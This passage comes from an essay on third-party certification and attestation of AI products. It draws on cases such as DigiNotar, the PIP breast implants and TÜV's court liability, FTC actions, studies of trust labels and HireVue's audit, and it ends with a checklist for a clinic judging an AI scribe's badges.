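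Logging became nearly universal because browsers required it. Google's *Certificate Transparency* describes how Chrome first required logging in 2015 for the most stringent type of certificate, then in 2016 for new certificates from the authority Symantec, and finally for all new certificates issued after 30 April 2018. Under this system, if DigiNotar's intruder had logged the google.com certificate, Google could have seen it, and if not, Chrome would have rejected it. Google might have learned of the first false certificates on 10 July, seven weeks before the Gmail user's message.

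Logs do not stop an authority from issuing a bad certificate, however, and somebody has to read them. In September 2025, Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* disclosed that an authority called Fina had issued twelve certificates for one of the internet company's best-known addresses without permission, the first in February 2024. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them. Cloudflare runs certificate logs itself, but iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS* reports that the company admitted failing to monitor them properly for its own address.

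A similar log for AI products could record each test result with the hash of the exact system tested, as Schnabl and colleagues propose for models. A three-doctor clinic is unlikely to check such a log every week, given that even a company as technical as Cloudflare can overlook entries about itself. A large buyer such as Supply Ontario could check the log for all its clinics and suspend a scribe from its list whenever the version in use no longer matched the version that passed.

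## What happens when an attestation proves false

DigiNotar went bankrupt 23 days after the public learned it had issued false web certificates. Few issuers lose so much so quickly, and some lose nothing. The potential loss matters to users even before an attestation proves false, because an issuer with a lot to lose is less likely to vouch carelessly.

### How a penalty supports belief

Suppose a certifier of AI scribes charges $60,000 per certificate and promises to pay $1 million whenever somebody discovers that a scribe it certified was unfit. In the earlier example, about 4.5% of the scribes that pass a good audit are unfit. If half of those are discovered, the promise costs a careful certifier about $23,000 per certificate, which leaves it a small profit after a $30,000 audit. A sham certifier that passes every scribe saves the $30,000, but 30% of its scribes are unfit, so the promise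 costs it $150,000 per certificate and soon ruins it. A manager who sees a certifier keep making such a promise therefore has a reason to believe its certificates, even if the promise is to somebody else.

If people discover only 5% of the unfit scribes, the promise costs the careful certifier about $2,000 and the sham one $15,000. Both then profit, and the sham one profits more. The promise is also worthless if the certifier has no assets with which to pay the million dollars. So a penalty is a reason to believe an attestation only if people find the errors and can make someone pay for them.

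### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, needed a notified body's approval to put the CE mark on its products, and chose the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. TÜV first approved PIP's quality system in October 1997. From 2004, after the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also examined the design file, which specified a silicone gel made by NuSil. TÜV did not have to test finished implants, and TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) states that it never tested any.

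From October 2002, PIP filled many implants with an unapproved gel. Medical Xpress (2017) reports that this industrial-grade gel was seven times cheaper than medical-grade silicone. The French doctors' newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that TÜV checked PIP's premises 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 without finding a breach. PIP's staff knew when the auditors were coming and hid the unapproved gel. The company also deleted its purchases of it from its computer records.

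But PIP did not falsify its records of what it bought from NuSil. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, recounts in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023) that those purchases fell sharply from 2002 and that PIP bought no NuSil gel in 2004. That year PIP made about 20,000 of the implants, which would have needed six tonnes of gel if each held 300 grams. TÜV's auditors had looked at the purchasing department, but by TÜV's account their job was to check that PIP ordered, received and stored materials according to the approved procedures. An auditor can do that without asking whether the company bought enough gel to fill its products.

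French health inspectors found the other gel in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. The gel could cause inflammation and the implants could rupture early, so the health ministry advised women to have them removed. The founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence.

The victims also needed someone who could pay them. PIP was bankrupt, and Le Quotidien du Médecin reported in 2013 that its managers had no money either. Courthouse News reported that the EU's Court of Justice upheld territorial limits in PIP's insurance in a case brought by a patient in Germany. That left TÜV as the obvious target. The lawsuits should therefore be read with some caution, because people with nobody else to sue will sue a solvent certifier whether or not it did a bad job.

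### What TÜV owed the patients

Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The German Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's court what European law required of a notified body.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But if evidence suggested that a device might break the rules, they had to take every step needed to meet their obligations. The court also ruled that notified bodies do this work to protect the devices' end users. It left national law to decide when those users can claim damages, as Palmer and Campbell (2017) note in *Elisabeth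 Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*.

Under the ruling, a notified body did not have to read business records until it had a warning sign, but at PIP the clearest warning sign was in those records. German judges dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because she had not established that TÜV had any such warning. In 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the Federal Court of Justice accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable for harm to patients. Even so, no claimant succeeded. TÜV counts more than 240 German decisions in its favour, the last in 2023, and says that Belgian, Italian and Spanish courts also rejected claims.

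The French cases went back and forth:

| Date | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Toulon commercial court | TÜV is liable |
| 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | TÜV met its obligations |
| January 2017 | Toulon commercial court | In two further cases, TÜV must make provisional payments of €3,000 each to about 20,000 women |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | The 2015 ruling is void, and the Paris appeal court must decide again |
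| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | TÜV is liable in the two cases from 2017 |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | TÜV is liable, but only from September 2006 |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | TÜV was at fault; the Lyon appeal court must reconsider the damages |

In February 2021, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence reported in *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) that it had admitted 13,456 claims. It turned away 6,205 women whose documents did not show that they had the implant model that TÜV certified. Later awards to individuals were larger than earlier ones, averaging €16,555 for one group of 13, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

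The Cour de cassation pointed out that TÜV's auditors had already looked at the purchasing records. The gel missing from those records was therefore a warning that called for an unannounced visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they expected auditors. So would a phone call to NuSil. The court sent the damages back because the appeal judges had blamed TÜV for implants made from April 2001, before the fraud began. In a companion ruling, *Pourvoi n° Z 22-11.541*, it rejected the Paris court's start date of September 2006 for TÜV's liability, since the gap in the records was visible earlier.

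TÜV argued that comparing purchases with output was complicated because auditors would have had to separate one gel from many other materials and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. It added that PIP's reported rupture rate had been normal, at about 0.04%, until late 2009. These arguments are a poor defence for missing a whole year in which PIP bought none of the product's main ingredient, though they would be a good one for missing a shortfall of a tenth.

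Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two more similar rulings, from January and June 2024. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) notes that the Lyon court's decision on damages could go to the Cour de cassation again. The Cour de cassation settled TÜV's fault more than 20 years after the fraud began. At 5% interest, a euro payable in 20 years is worth 38 cents today, so a penalty that far off deters much less, even if it is certain.

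The scandal also changed the rules. The EU's 2017 law on medical devices requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years. The AI Act requires periodic audits of a provider's quality system but does not require any of them to be unannounced.

### Whether a user may rely on a certificate the maker bought

Most of the patients had probably never heard of TÜV. They trusted their surgeons, who trusted the CE mark. French law still allows a claim, because anyone harmed by another's fault can sue, even if they had no contract and never read the certificate. This rule suits attestation chains, since the people at the end of them seldom read the documents.

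Courts elsewhere have often started from what the attester promised, and to whom. In 1924 the accountants Touche, Niven certified the balance sheet of Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer in New York, and supplied 32 copies for the company to show others. The balance sheet showed a net worth of more than $1 million, but the company was insolvent and its books contained invented sales. A lender called Ultramares relied on a copy and lost its money. In 1931 Benjamin Cardozo, New York's chief judge, ruled that Ultramares could not sue the accountants for mere carelessness, because one slip could then make them liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But he let Ultramares pursue a claim for fraud, which could include certifying accounts without any genuine belief in them. His ruling would therefore not protect an auditor from a fraud claim for signing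 a SOC 2 report without testing anything, as DeepDelver alleges Delve's auditors did.

The British House of Lords reached a similar result in *Caparo v Dickman* (1990). Caparo bought shares in an electronics company, Fidelity, whose accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million. Caparo said the accounts should have shown a loss of more than £400,000. The judges held that Fidelity's auditors owed Caparo no duty of care, because the law requires audits so that shareholders can supervise the directors, not so that investors can pick shares.

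On balance, this reasoning helps the PIP patients. If an auditor's duty depends on whom the audit is meant to serve, the patients can cite the EU court's statement that notified bodies exist to protect end users. Caparo had no such statement to cite. An American shopper made a similar argument in 1969. She had bought shoes that carried the magazine *Good Housekeeping*'s seal, slipped on a vinyl floor and sued the publisher, Hearst. A California appeal court let the case proceed because Hearst had lent its seal to persuade people like her to buy.

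A clinic's claim against the certifier of an AI scribe would probably depend on the wording of the certificate. A certifier that lets vendors show its mark to clinics has invited them to rely on it, but it can fairly limit that reliance to what it certified. If a scribe invented drugs in its notes, the clinic would have little claim against an auditor who had attested only to the vendor's management meetings.

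### Why unlimited liability could leave nobody to audit

Olivier Aumaître, a lawyer for the PIP victims, estimated that €15,000 for each of 400,000 women would come to €6 billion. That was about three times the annual revenue of the whole TÜV Rheinland group. If one certified manufacturer in 10,000 caused such a disaster each year and its certifier had to pay for all of it, the certifier would need €600,000 a year from every client to cover the risk. Insurers might refuse to cover it at any price, and careful certifiers would be the first to leave the market, because they have the most to lose. AI evaluators are even more exposed, since a non-profit such as METR could not pay for one serious accident involving a model it had examined.

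The argument is strong against making certifiers pay for every failure, but weaker against making them pay for their own carelessness, since a certifier that does its job properly should then owe nothing. However, judges rule after the scandal, when a gap in a purchase ledger looks more obvious than it did before. A cap on damages deals with much of this problem. Germany caps what a merely careless auditor owes a listed company at €16 million per audit, with no cap for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing, and German companies still find auditors.

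An auditor can lose its business as well as pay damages. In March 2002, prosecutors charged Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, which had employed about 85,000 people, with obstructing justice because its staff had shredded Enron documents. Clients left at once. A jury convicted the firm in June, and by the end of August it had given up auditing listed companies. In 2005 the US Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge's instructions to the jury were wrong, but the firm had already collapsed.

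Andersen's collapse should have frightened every other auditor, but it also cut the number of giant accounting firms from five to four, and the authorities did not want to be left with three. When KPMG admitted in 2005 to helping clients evade tax, prosecutors accepted $456 million and let it stay in business. A firm too important to close has less reason to fear the harshest penalty, and the same could one day be true of the few organisations able to assess frontier AI.

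### What a false statement about AI costs today

A clinic misled by a certification badge would first look to its contract for compensation. Software vendors commonly limit their liability to a year's fees. If an AI scribe costs $100 a month per doctor, a three-doctor practice could recover at most $3,600 under that limit. The badge may not be part of the contract, so the clinic should ask the vendor to include the certificate, its scope and a duty to tell the clinic if the certificate is lost.

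The clinic has no contract with the auditor. In many US states, a careless auditor is liable to a limited group of people it meant to inform. If the report's use is restricted, as with Schellman's report on OneTrust, an expert buyer might have a claim when the clinic manager, who most needs the auditor's word, would not.

Government agencies can act even if no customer sues. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought or completed the first three of these cases in 2025, and federal prosecutors and the securities regulator brought the fourth.

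| Company | Claim | What the authorities alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workado | Its detector recognised AI-written text with 98% accuracy | Independent tests found 53% on general text | An order to stop, with no fine |
| accessiBe | Its AI tool could make any website meet accessibility guidelines | The claim was false, and reviews that looked independent came from people with ties to the company | $1 million |
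| DoNotPay | Its "robot lawyer" could do a human lawyer's work | The company had never tested this | $193,000 |
| Nate | Its app made purchases automatically | Contractors completed them by hand | Criminal and civil fraud charges against the founder |

The slightly older case of Pieces Technologies is the closest to the clinic's problem. Pieces sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. The attorney general of Texas alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. In September 2024, Pieces agreed to explain how it calculates such figures and to disclose its products' risks, but it paid no penalty and denied wrongdoing.

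These sums are modest, partly because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind. Breaking an FTC order carries a penalty of more than $50,000 per violation, so a company risks more the second time. California's SB 53 allows larger penalties, but not for claims about a scribe's accuracy.

All these penalties fell on companies that made claims about their own products. Outside assessors have less to fear so far. The FTC can pursue them, as it did TRUSTe, and in 2011 it acted against Tested Green, which had sold environmental certificates to more than 100 businesses without testing anything. But no comparable case has yet established the penalty for a false AI certificate. The threat of removal from California's register of AI auditors may eventually be a stronger deterrent.

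### Legal protection in return for certification

Some reformers want to make developers harder to sue if they pass an assessment. An early version of California's SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against claims for injury and property damage. Dean Ball, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), proposed that licensed private bodies certify developers, who would then not be liable when customers misuse their models. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced the same year, would require less of developers. It would protect them from many lawsuits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their products, provided they publish model cards and design specifications. Under that bill, a clinic's patients could lose a claim against a developer because the developer had published documents about its own model.

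The best argument for protecting certified developers from liability is that liability can discourage companies from looking for faults. A developer that commissions a thorough audit creates evidence that future plaintiffs can use against it. New York employers seem to have kept unfavorable bias audits private for this reason. With protection, certified developers would have less to fear from an honest report and would know in advance what the law expects. Victims might also benefit if a developer accepted an outside assessment it would otherwise have refused and fixed a dangerous fault as a result.

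Protecting certified developers from lawsuits makes a certificate more valuable without making the assessment any better. If a certificate brings in $1 million of sales, a developer has some reason to look for a lenient certifier. If it also blocks $100 million of lawsuits, the incentive is about a hundred times as large. A false certificate would then make an unsafe product look safe and also prevent the people it harmed from claiming damages. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly built system of assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

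The US SAFETY Act of 2002 limits lawsuits over anti-terrorism products and services that the Department of Homeland Security has approved. After a gunman killed 58 people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, the resort company MGM sued more than 1,000 victims, asking judges to rule that the Act barred their claims because its security contractor had been certified. MGM later agreed to pay up to $800 million, so the certification gave neither side much certainty about liability.

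A useful safeguard in Ball's plan is that developers would lose their protection if the government revoked their certifier's licence for negligence, which would give them a reason to prefer a strict certifier. Broad protection still looks premature. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, the Center for Democracy and Technology describes effective assessment of AI as an open technical and policy challenge, and nobody should lose the right to sue because an unproven test came out well. It would be easier to defend protecting a developer only for the specific property tested, and only if it gave the assessor everything relevant and somebody solvent stayed liable for the rest.

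### How false attestations come to light

A penalty has no effect until somebody finds the falsehood, and routine audits seldom do. Leaked files exposed Delve, and a Gmail user's browser flagged a fraudulent DigiNotar certificate. Journalists reported on Nate's human workers three years before prosecutors acted. A government inspection uncovered the falsehood at PIP after reports of implant ruptures had risen.

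Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found the same pattern in company accounts. Among 216 alleged frauds at large US companies, employees exposed 17%, the media 13% and auditors 10%. Employees know the most but often suffer for speaking up, so some laws reward those who do. In July 2025, the gene-sequencing company Illumina paid $9.8 million to settle US government allegations that it had falsely claimed its software met ISO and NIST security standards. The former employee who brought the case received $1.9 million.

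The same three economists later used Andersen's collapse to estimate how much fraud stays hidden. Andersen's former clients all needed new auditors, who had strong reason to scrutinize the old accounts. The economists compared the frauds that emerged at these companies with those at others, and estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds are normally detected. If the new auditors missed some, the true share detected is lower.

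How much a certifier's clean record should reassure users depends on how often false certificates come to light. Suppose a certifier has issued 100 certificates and each has an independent 5% chance of being false. If a third of false certificates come to light, there is a 19% chance that the certifier's record will still be clean. If only one in 20 comes to light, the chance is 78%, and a clean record is very weak evidence that its certificates are true. With AI scribes, false certificates probably come to light more often when the problem is invented drugs, some of which doctors will notice, than when it is poor security.

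Leaks and accidents don't reveal a random sample of false attestations, so they can't show how many remain. That number can be estimated by repeating a random sample of audits, as engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

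## What users take from a mark and what they can check

Most users will see only the mark, no matter how many audits are repeated. Its effect on them depends on what they think it means, and researchers have begun to test this with labels for AI products.

### How much a label raises trust

In one of the first studies, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) asked 302 people, representative of the Swiss population in age and gender, how much they would trust AI systems described in short written scenarios. Participants then learned about the Digital Trust Label, an existing Swiss mark with 35 criteria, and rated the same systems again as if the systems had earned it. On a scale from 0 to 100, average trust rose from 49 to 58 for high-stakes uses such as medical diagnosis, and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes uses such as recommending music. The standardised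 effects on trust and willingness to use the systems ranged from 0.27 to 0.51, conventionally considered small to medium.

The same people gave both ratings, with an explanation of the label in between, so they could easily guess what the researchers were looking for. No comparison group rated the systems twice without hearing about a label.

In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by showing different people different marks, and found hardly any effect. Their 520 participants imagined inheriting €100,000 and decided how much of it an advisor should invest. Some got a human advisor. The others got a robo-advisor with no mark, one with a certificate from TÜV (a name Germans know from car inspections), or one that was "formally verified", meaning that a mathematical proof showed it would respect clients' attitudes to risk. Average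 trust in the three robo-advisors was 3.16, 3.06 and 3.04 out of 5, respectively. The average investments were about €51,700, €54,500 and €56,000, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

One possible reason is that people who saw the TÜV certificate also read that it did not ensure the robo-advisor worked correctly, a disclaimer few vendors would print beside a badge. Another is that the money was imaginary, so participants had little reason to study the certificate. Tausch and colleagues did find that people who saw the verified robo-advisor felt they understood it better than those who saw the unmarked one.

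Labels with several grades seem to have clearer effects. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026), 100 people looked at invented smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label. A better grade raised their trust, their intention to use the product and the price they thought it was worth. They rated unlabelled products about the same as those with a middling grade.

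That is too generous if bad products are more likely to lack a label. When labelling is voluntary, a maker that expects the lowest grade can do better by not applying. In the clinic example where the logo is carefully controlled, a missing badge should lower the manager's confidence from 70% to 22% if every scribe had gone through the audit. Many real vendors have never sought an audit, so a missing badge should lower confidence by less than that, but it should still lower it somewhat where most competitors have one.

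People also care who issues the mark. Blösser and Weihrauch, in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, asked 404 people in the UK how far they would approve of a particular kind of organisation certifying AI for uses such as reading medical scans and pricing insurance. On a scale from 1 to 7, approval averaged 4.79 for the government and 4.47 for non-governmental organisations. Commercial third parties averaged 4.19, almost the same as companies declaring their own compliance, at 4.17.

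Participants thus trusted a commercial certifier no more than a company vouching for itself. They may have had good reason, since the company usually pays the certifier, but Blösser and Weihrauch suspect that some did not understand the difference. In either case, a strict commercial certifier would struggle to convince participants that its mark was more trustworthy than a vendor's promise.

### Whether trust follows quality

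A label that raises trust benefits the vendor, but it benefits users only if it raises their trust more in good systems than in bad ones. If it adds nine points to both, users are no better at telling the two apart. The Swiss, British and traffic-light studies used hypothetical products, so they could not test whether people trusted better products more.

In a study by Tausch and colleagues, participants invested and then learned that over five years the advisor had either gained 10% a year or lost 3% a year. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher after the gain than after the loss, a far larger difference than any certificate made. But the researchers had told participants that market conditions were partly responsible, so people were judging the advisor by a single result that was partly luck.

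OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises a more direct test, in which 644 people used an AI to identify bacterial infestations. The researchers varied whether the AI had a certificate and how reliable it was. Before using the AI, participants who saw the certificate trusted it more (3.53 against 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant. After using it, participants based their trust mainly on how reliable it had been. A certified AI that performed badly disappointed people more than an uncertified one, and this reduced their trust. The certificate's one benefit with the unreliable AI was that people followed its correct advice more often.

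These results are reassuring about errors users can see. A doctor who reads every note will discover invented drugs in much the same way whether or not the vendor's website displays a badge. But the doctor won't learn from daily work that the vendor stores recordings carelessly, so if a security badge makes the clinic less watchful at the start, experience may never correct that.

*New paper in ACM Computer-Human Interaction (CHI) 2026* (Cau, 2026) introduces another test, a simulated market that Cau studied with Alexander Erlei and four other researchers. It draws on the theory of the "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot tell good used cars from bad ones refuse to pay a good car's price, so owners of good cars stop selling. The researchers varied how many of the AI systems on offer were poor and how much participants were told about them, then compared participants' choices with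 those of a perfectly rational buyer. Even partial disclosure could improve participants' choices.

Warnings can change people's opinions of an AI system without changing their behaviour. In the experiment reported in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot, which tends to tell users what they want to hear. Explicit warnings about this tendency lowered people's trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had only a limited effect on how far the chatbot's advice swayed them. Most label studies measure only what people say about a system, so their results may be a poor guide to what people would do.

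### What people think a mark means

A mark can also raise trust in something it doesn't cover. Tausch and colleagues cite a study by Houston and Taylor (1999) of WebTrust, a seal for websites' business practices and security. Shoppers who saw the seal expected better products. A clinic manager makes the same mistake by taking a SOC 2 badge as evidence of accurate notes.

Some of the confusion comes from ordinary words with special meanings. Under "reliability", one of its four headings, the Swiss Digital Trust Label requires the provider to safeguard the continuity of its service, among other requirements. A scribe could meet that requirement by never going offline, even if it invented a drug in every tenth note. Scharowski and colleagues also interviewed 12 people about the label. Eleven thought the security criteria matched what they expected, but only two thought the same of the criteria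 for "fair user interaction". Some interviewees noticed that the label gave no accuracy figures and worried that it could encourage "blind trust".

People who work with AI can misread labels too. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) showed 16 practitioners a label for image-recognition models, modelled on the EU's energy labels for appliances. One, an engineer at an IT company, took a good "robustness" score to mean that the model rarely hallucinated, when it meant that the model performed well on deliberately altered images. The practitioners also disagreed about who should issue such labels. Some wanted a central authority, while others preferred a method that anybody could run and check.

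OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?* summarises interviews with 15 laypeople and 15 experts. Both groups wanted an independent certifier, but the laypeople viewed certification more favourably. They preferred yearly checks, while the experts wanted checks tied to updates. The experts are right about timing, at least for products like AI scribes, whose models can change between yearly checks.

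### HireVue's audit

Users also often mistake an audit of one product, or one use of it, for a verdict on everything the company sells. The American company HireVue sells software that scores job applicants' recorded interviews. In January 2021, it announced that it had dropped facial analysis and that an outside audit by ORCAA, a firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, had gone well. HireVue quoted ORCAA's conclusion that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

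ORCAA had examined only HireVue's ready-made assessments for people early in their careers, such as students applying for a first job. Alex Engler, a Brookings Institution researcher who had read ORCAA's report, wrote in Fast Company that HireVue had mischaracterised it. He said the audit did not support a conclusion about all of the company's assessments and had not covered the practices critics had complained about most, including facial analysis. Other people could download the report only after accepting conditions on its use.

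In HireVue's defense, no law required an audit at the time, and most of its competitors had not published one. A standard product for a common kind of hiring was a sensible place for an auditor to start. HireVue had already stopped putting facial analysis into new assessments in early 2020, so auditing that feature would have done little to help future applicants. The quotation was genuine, and anyone who obtained the report could see which use ORCAA had examined.

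These points justify the decision to commission the audit better than they justify the quotation. Without its scope, ORCAA's sentence seems to cover every HireVue assessment. It could have reassured an applicant whom HireVue scored with a model built for one employer, although ORCAA had not examined that model. The conditions on the report also discouraged journalists and researchers from correcting this impression. A rule for vendors would be to state the product, the use and the date in the same sentence as any conclusion they quote, and to let anyone read the report it comes from.

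### Five ways for a novice to judge an expert

A user who knows what a mark covers still has to decide whether to believe its issuer. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He identified five sources of evidence:

1. the arguments each expert gives, and how well they answer the other's
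2. whether further experts agree
3. what other experts think of their competence, including formal credentials
4. their interests and biases
5. their track records.

Arguments are much less useful as evidence when the expert is an institution. Goldman's novice can watch two experts debate and notice that one of them never answers an objection, although Goldman warned that a smooth speaker may simply be good at debating. A certificate contains no argument, and usually nobody disputes it. The manager can compare arguments only when a dispute becomes public, as with HireVue or Delve, and can then see whether each side answers the other's objections.

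Agreement among institutions is easy to find, but it adds little evidence if they share a checklist or copy one another. Appraisals by other experts are also common, because accreditation and peer review exist to provide them, and they are easier to look up than an individual's reputation. But accreditation in food safety is not evidence of competence in AI, and the manager also has to trust the accreditation body.

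An auditor's interests are probably the best evidence for an ordinary user. Users can ask who hired the auditor without technical knowledge, and the Gujarat experiment showed how much the answer can matter. But this source of evidence, which Goldman identifies, is less useful for choosing among certifiers because vendors pay nearly all of them.

Users should in principle be able to learn more from an institution's track record than from a person's, because a certifier may issue hundreds of certificates a year. In Goldman's example, a novice cannot follow an astronomer's calculations but can see whether the predicted eclipse happens. Users can likewise see errors in a scribe's notes, but they cannot see most security failures. Certifiers also seldom publish how many applicants they refused, and a good record may reflect the work of staff who have since left.

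### What the clinic manager can check

Goldman's sources and the failures in earlier cases suggest seven questions for the manager to ask about each badge. They are in this order because a bad answer to an early one often makes the later ones pointless. For example, there is no reason to look for exclusions in a forged certificate.

| Question | What the manager can do in minutes | What needs a professional buyer or a regulator |
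|---|---|---|
| Is it genuine and listed? | Search the certifier's register, or email the certifier | Inspect the certifier; punish forgery |
| Does the scope fit? | Look for the scribe's name and the property that matters | Judge whether the requirements suit clinical work |
| Is it current? | Compare the dates and ask when the model last changed | Require notice of updates; confirm which version is running |
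| Who tested it, and with what access? | Find the assessor's name and ask whether it tested notes or read documents | Read the assessor's files; repeat some tests |
| Who paid? | Ask who chose the assessor and whether earlier audits failed | Assign assessors; demand a list of abandoned audits |
| What did it leave out? | Read the auditor's opinion and the list of exclusions | Examine the suppliers that the audit excluded |
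| Who answers for errors? | Find the liability clause and a contact for complaints | Negotiate the clause; investigate and impose fines |

To check an ISO/IEC 42001 mark, the manager can search the certifier's website or IAF CertSearch, a public database of accredited management-system certificates. A missing entry is a reason to write to the certifier, but it doesn't prove forgery, because the certifier may be unaccredited or slow to update its records. SOC 2 reports have no similar public lookup, so the manager has to ask the vendor for the report and will probably have to sign a confidentiality agreement first.

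Before looking at the scope, the manager should write down what the clinic needs, perhaps "the right drugs in the notes" and "recordings that stay private". Both badges may be relevant to privacy, but neither is evidence that the scribe records drugs correctly. Learning more about the auditors won't change that, so the manager should test the scribe's accuracy on staged consultations. Comparing the list of needs with the scope takes about five minutes and will probably correct more mistaken trust than the other six checks, because genuine badges that cover the wrong thing are much more common than forged ones.

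If a SOC 2 report covers the year to September and the manager reads it in March, the vendor may offer a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed since September. The vendor's management writes this letter, so it is first-party evidence even though it arrives with an auditor's report.

The auditor's opinion can also exclude the clinic's own duties. SOC 2 reports usually list what customers must do for the controls to work, such as closing the accounts of staff who leave. If the clinic leaves a former receptionist's account open, the auditor's favourable opinion gives no assurance against misuse of that account. Few customers seem likely to expect a report about their vendor to include tasks for them.

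The manager can put the remaining questions to the vendor in one email. The answers will be the vendor's own word, but they are still evidence. Suppose 90% of vendors with fit scribes would answer fully, but only 40% of vendors with unfit ones would. A full answer would raise the manager's confidence from 70% to 84%, while a refusal would lower it to 28%, so an evasive reply deserves more attention than a helpful one.

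These checks would not expose a competent fraud. If an auditor signed a plausible report without testing anything, the auditor's name would still be real, the dates would be right and the scope would fit.

### Whether this gives users back the work

One objection is that the clinic relied on certificates to avoid this work, and that third-party assurance saves no effort if every buyer has to investigate the assessors.

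The checks take much less time than the work they rely on, however. Catching a rare error could mean comparing thousands of notes with what patients said, while checking whether the certificate names the scribe takes a few minutes. People already check medicines in a similar way, reading the name and expiry date on the packet without repeating the clinical trial.

A clinic that uses 40 software products and spends an hour a year checking each one will lose a working week every year, and most clinics will reasonably decide not to bother. It would be better for one buyer to make the checks on behalf of many. If Supply Ontario had spent two working days on each of its 20 approved vendors, it would have used 40 days. If 5,000 clinicians each spent an hour checking one vendor, they would use more than 600 days and learn less. The agency would not have needed any expertise to notice that the third-party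 documents were missing.

Where no such buyer exists, a few careful customers can protect the rest, but only if the certifier acts on their reports and tells people. Suppose a vendor shows a forged certificate to 100 clinics, and each has an independent 5% chance of contacting the certifier. The chance that at least one does is more than 99%. The suspicious buyers in DeepDelver's account, however, protected only themselves. Certifiers could fix this at little expense by publishing a list of false marks and making it easy to report one.

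The objection holds for people who do not choose the system. A patient rarely picks the clinic's scribe, and an applicant who objects to HireVue may have to give up the job. Telling them to read a certificate's scope would be useless, because they could not act on what they learned. The clinic or employer chose the system and can refuse to buy it, so it should make the checks and show the results to anyone who asks.
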